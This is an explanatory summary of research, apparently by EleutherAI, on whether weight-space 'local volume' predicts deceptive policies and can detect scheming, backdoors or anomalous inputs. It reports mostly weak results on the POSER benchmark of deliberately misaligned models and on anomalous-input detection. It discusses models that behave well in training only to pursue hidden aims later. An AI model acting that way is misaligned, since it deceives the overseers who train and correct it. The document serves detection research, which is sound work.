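In AI safety, the hope was to predict what kind of policy training will produce. An honest model might have the same training loss as a deceptive one, which behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later. Which one training produces depends on how much weight space each kind of policy occupies and how SGD moves through it. One argument for expecting deception is that many more hidden aims than intended ones would lead a model to behave well in training. Counting possibilities this way can mislead badly. In the digit experiment of Mingard and colleagues, accurate labellings were a tiny fraction of the possible ones, yet they received almost all the probability.

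Nobody can yet calculate this for policies of any interest. The calculation would also have to be very precise, because a 1% error in the exponent of the Pythia estimate would change the volume by 3.6 million orders of magnitude, enough to hide almost any difference between two policies. And the volume around one network is only part of the total for all the networks that behave the same way.

Scherlis and Belrose hoped, more modestly, that local volume might help detect scheming or hidden backdoors in an existing model. Their research group, EleutherAI, followed this up by first measuring the volume around randomly initialised networks with different depths, activation functions and weight scales. More layers and larger weights should have produced more complex functions and so smaller volumes, but the measurements did not show this. The group also trained networks on modular addition using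 two different activation functions. The two kinds of network had similar volumes, but one learned to generalise more often than the other.

EleutherAI then tried local volume on POSER, a benchmark that includes models deliberately trained to be misaligned. EleutherAI reasoned that a model with a hidden strategy might depend on more finely tuned weights, so its behaviour should change more when someone adds noise to them. On average, the misaligned models' behaviour changed slightly less than that of the aligned ones, and the measure was mediocre at telling the two groups apart. Adding noise to activations instead of weights did separate them, as the POSER paper had found.

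Local volume also did badly at flagging inputs on which a model behaves abnormally. Treating inputs with small volumes as suspicious scored 0.38, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more elaborate version scored 0.57, while the best method based on activations scored 0.76. EleutherAI does not plan to pursue local volume further and is now studying how a model's behaviour responds to changes in its training data.
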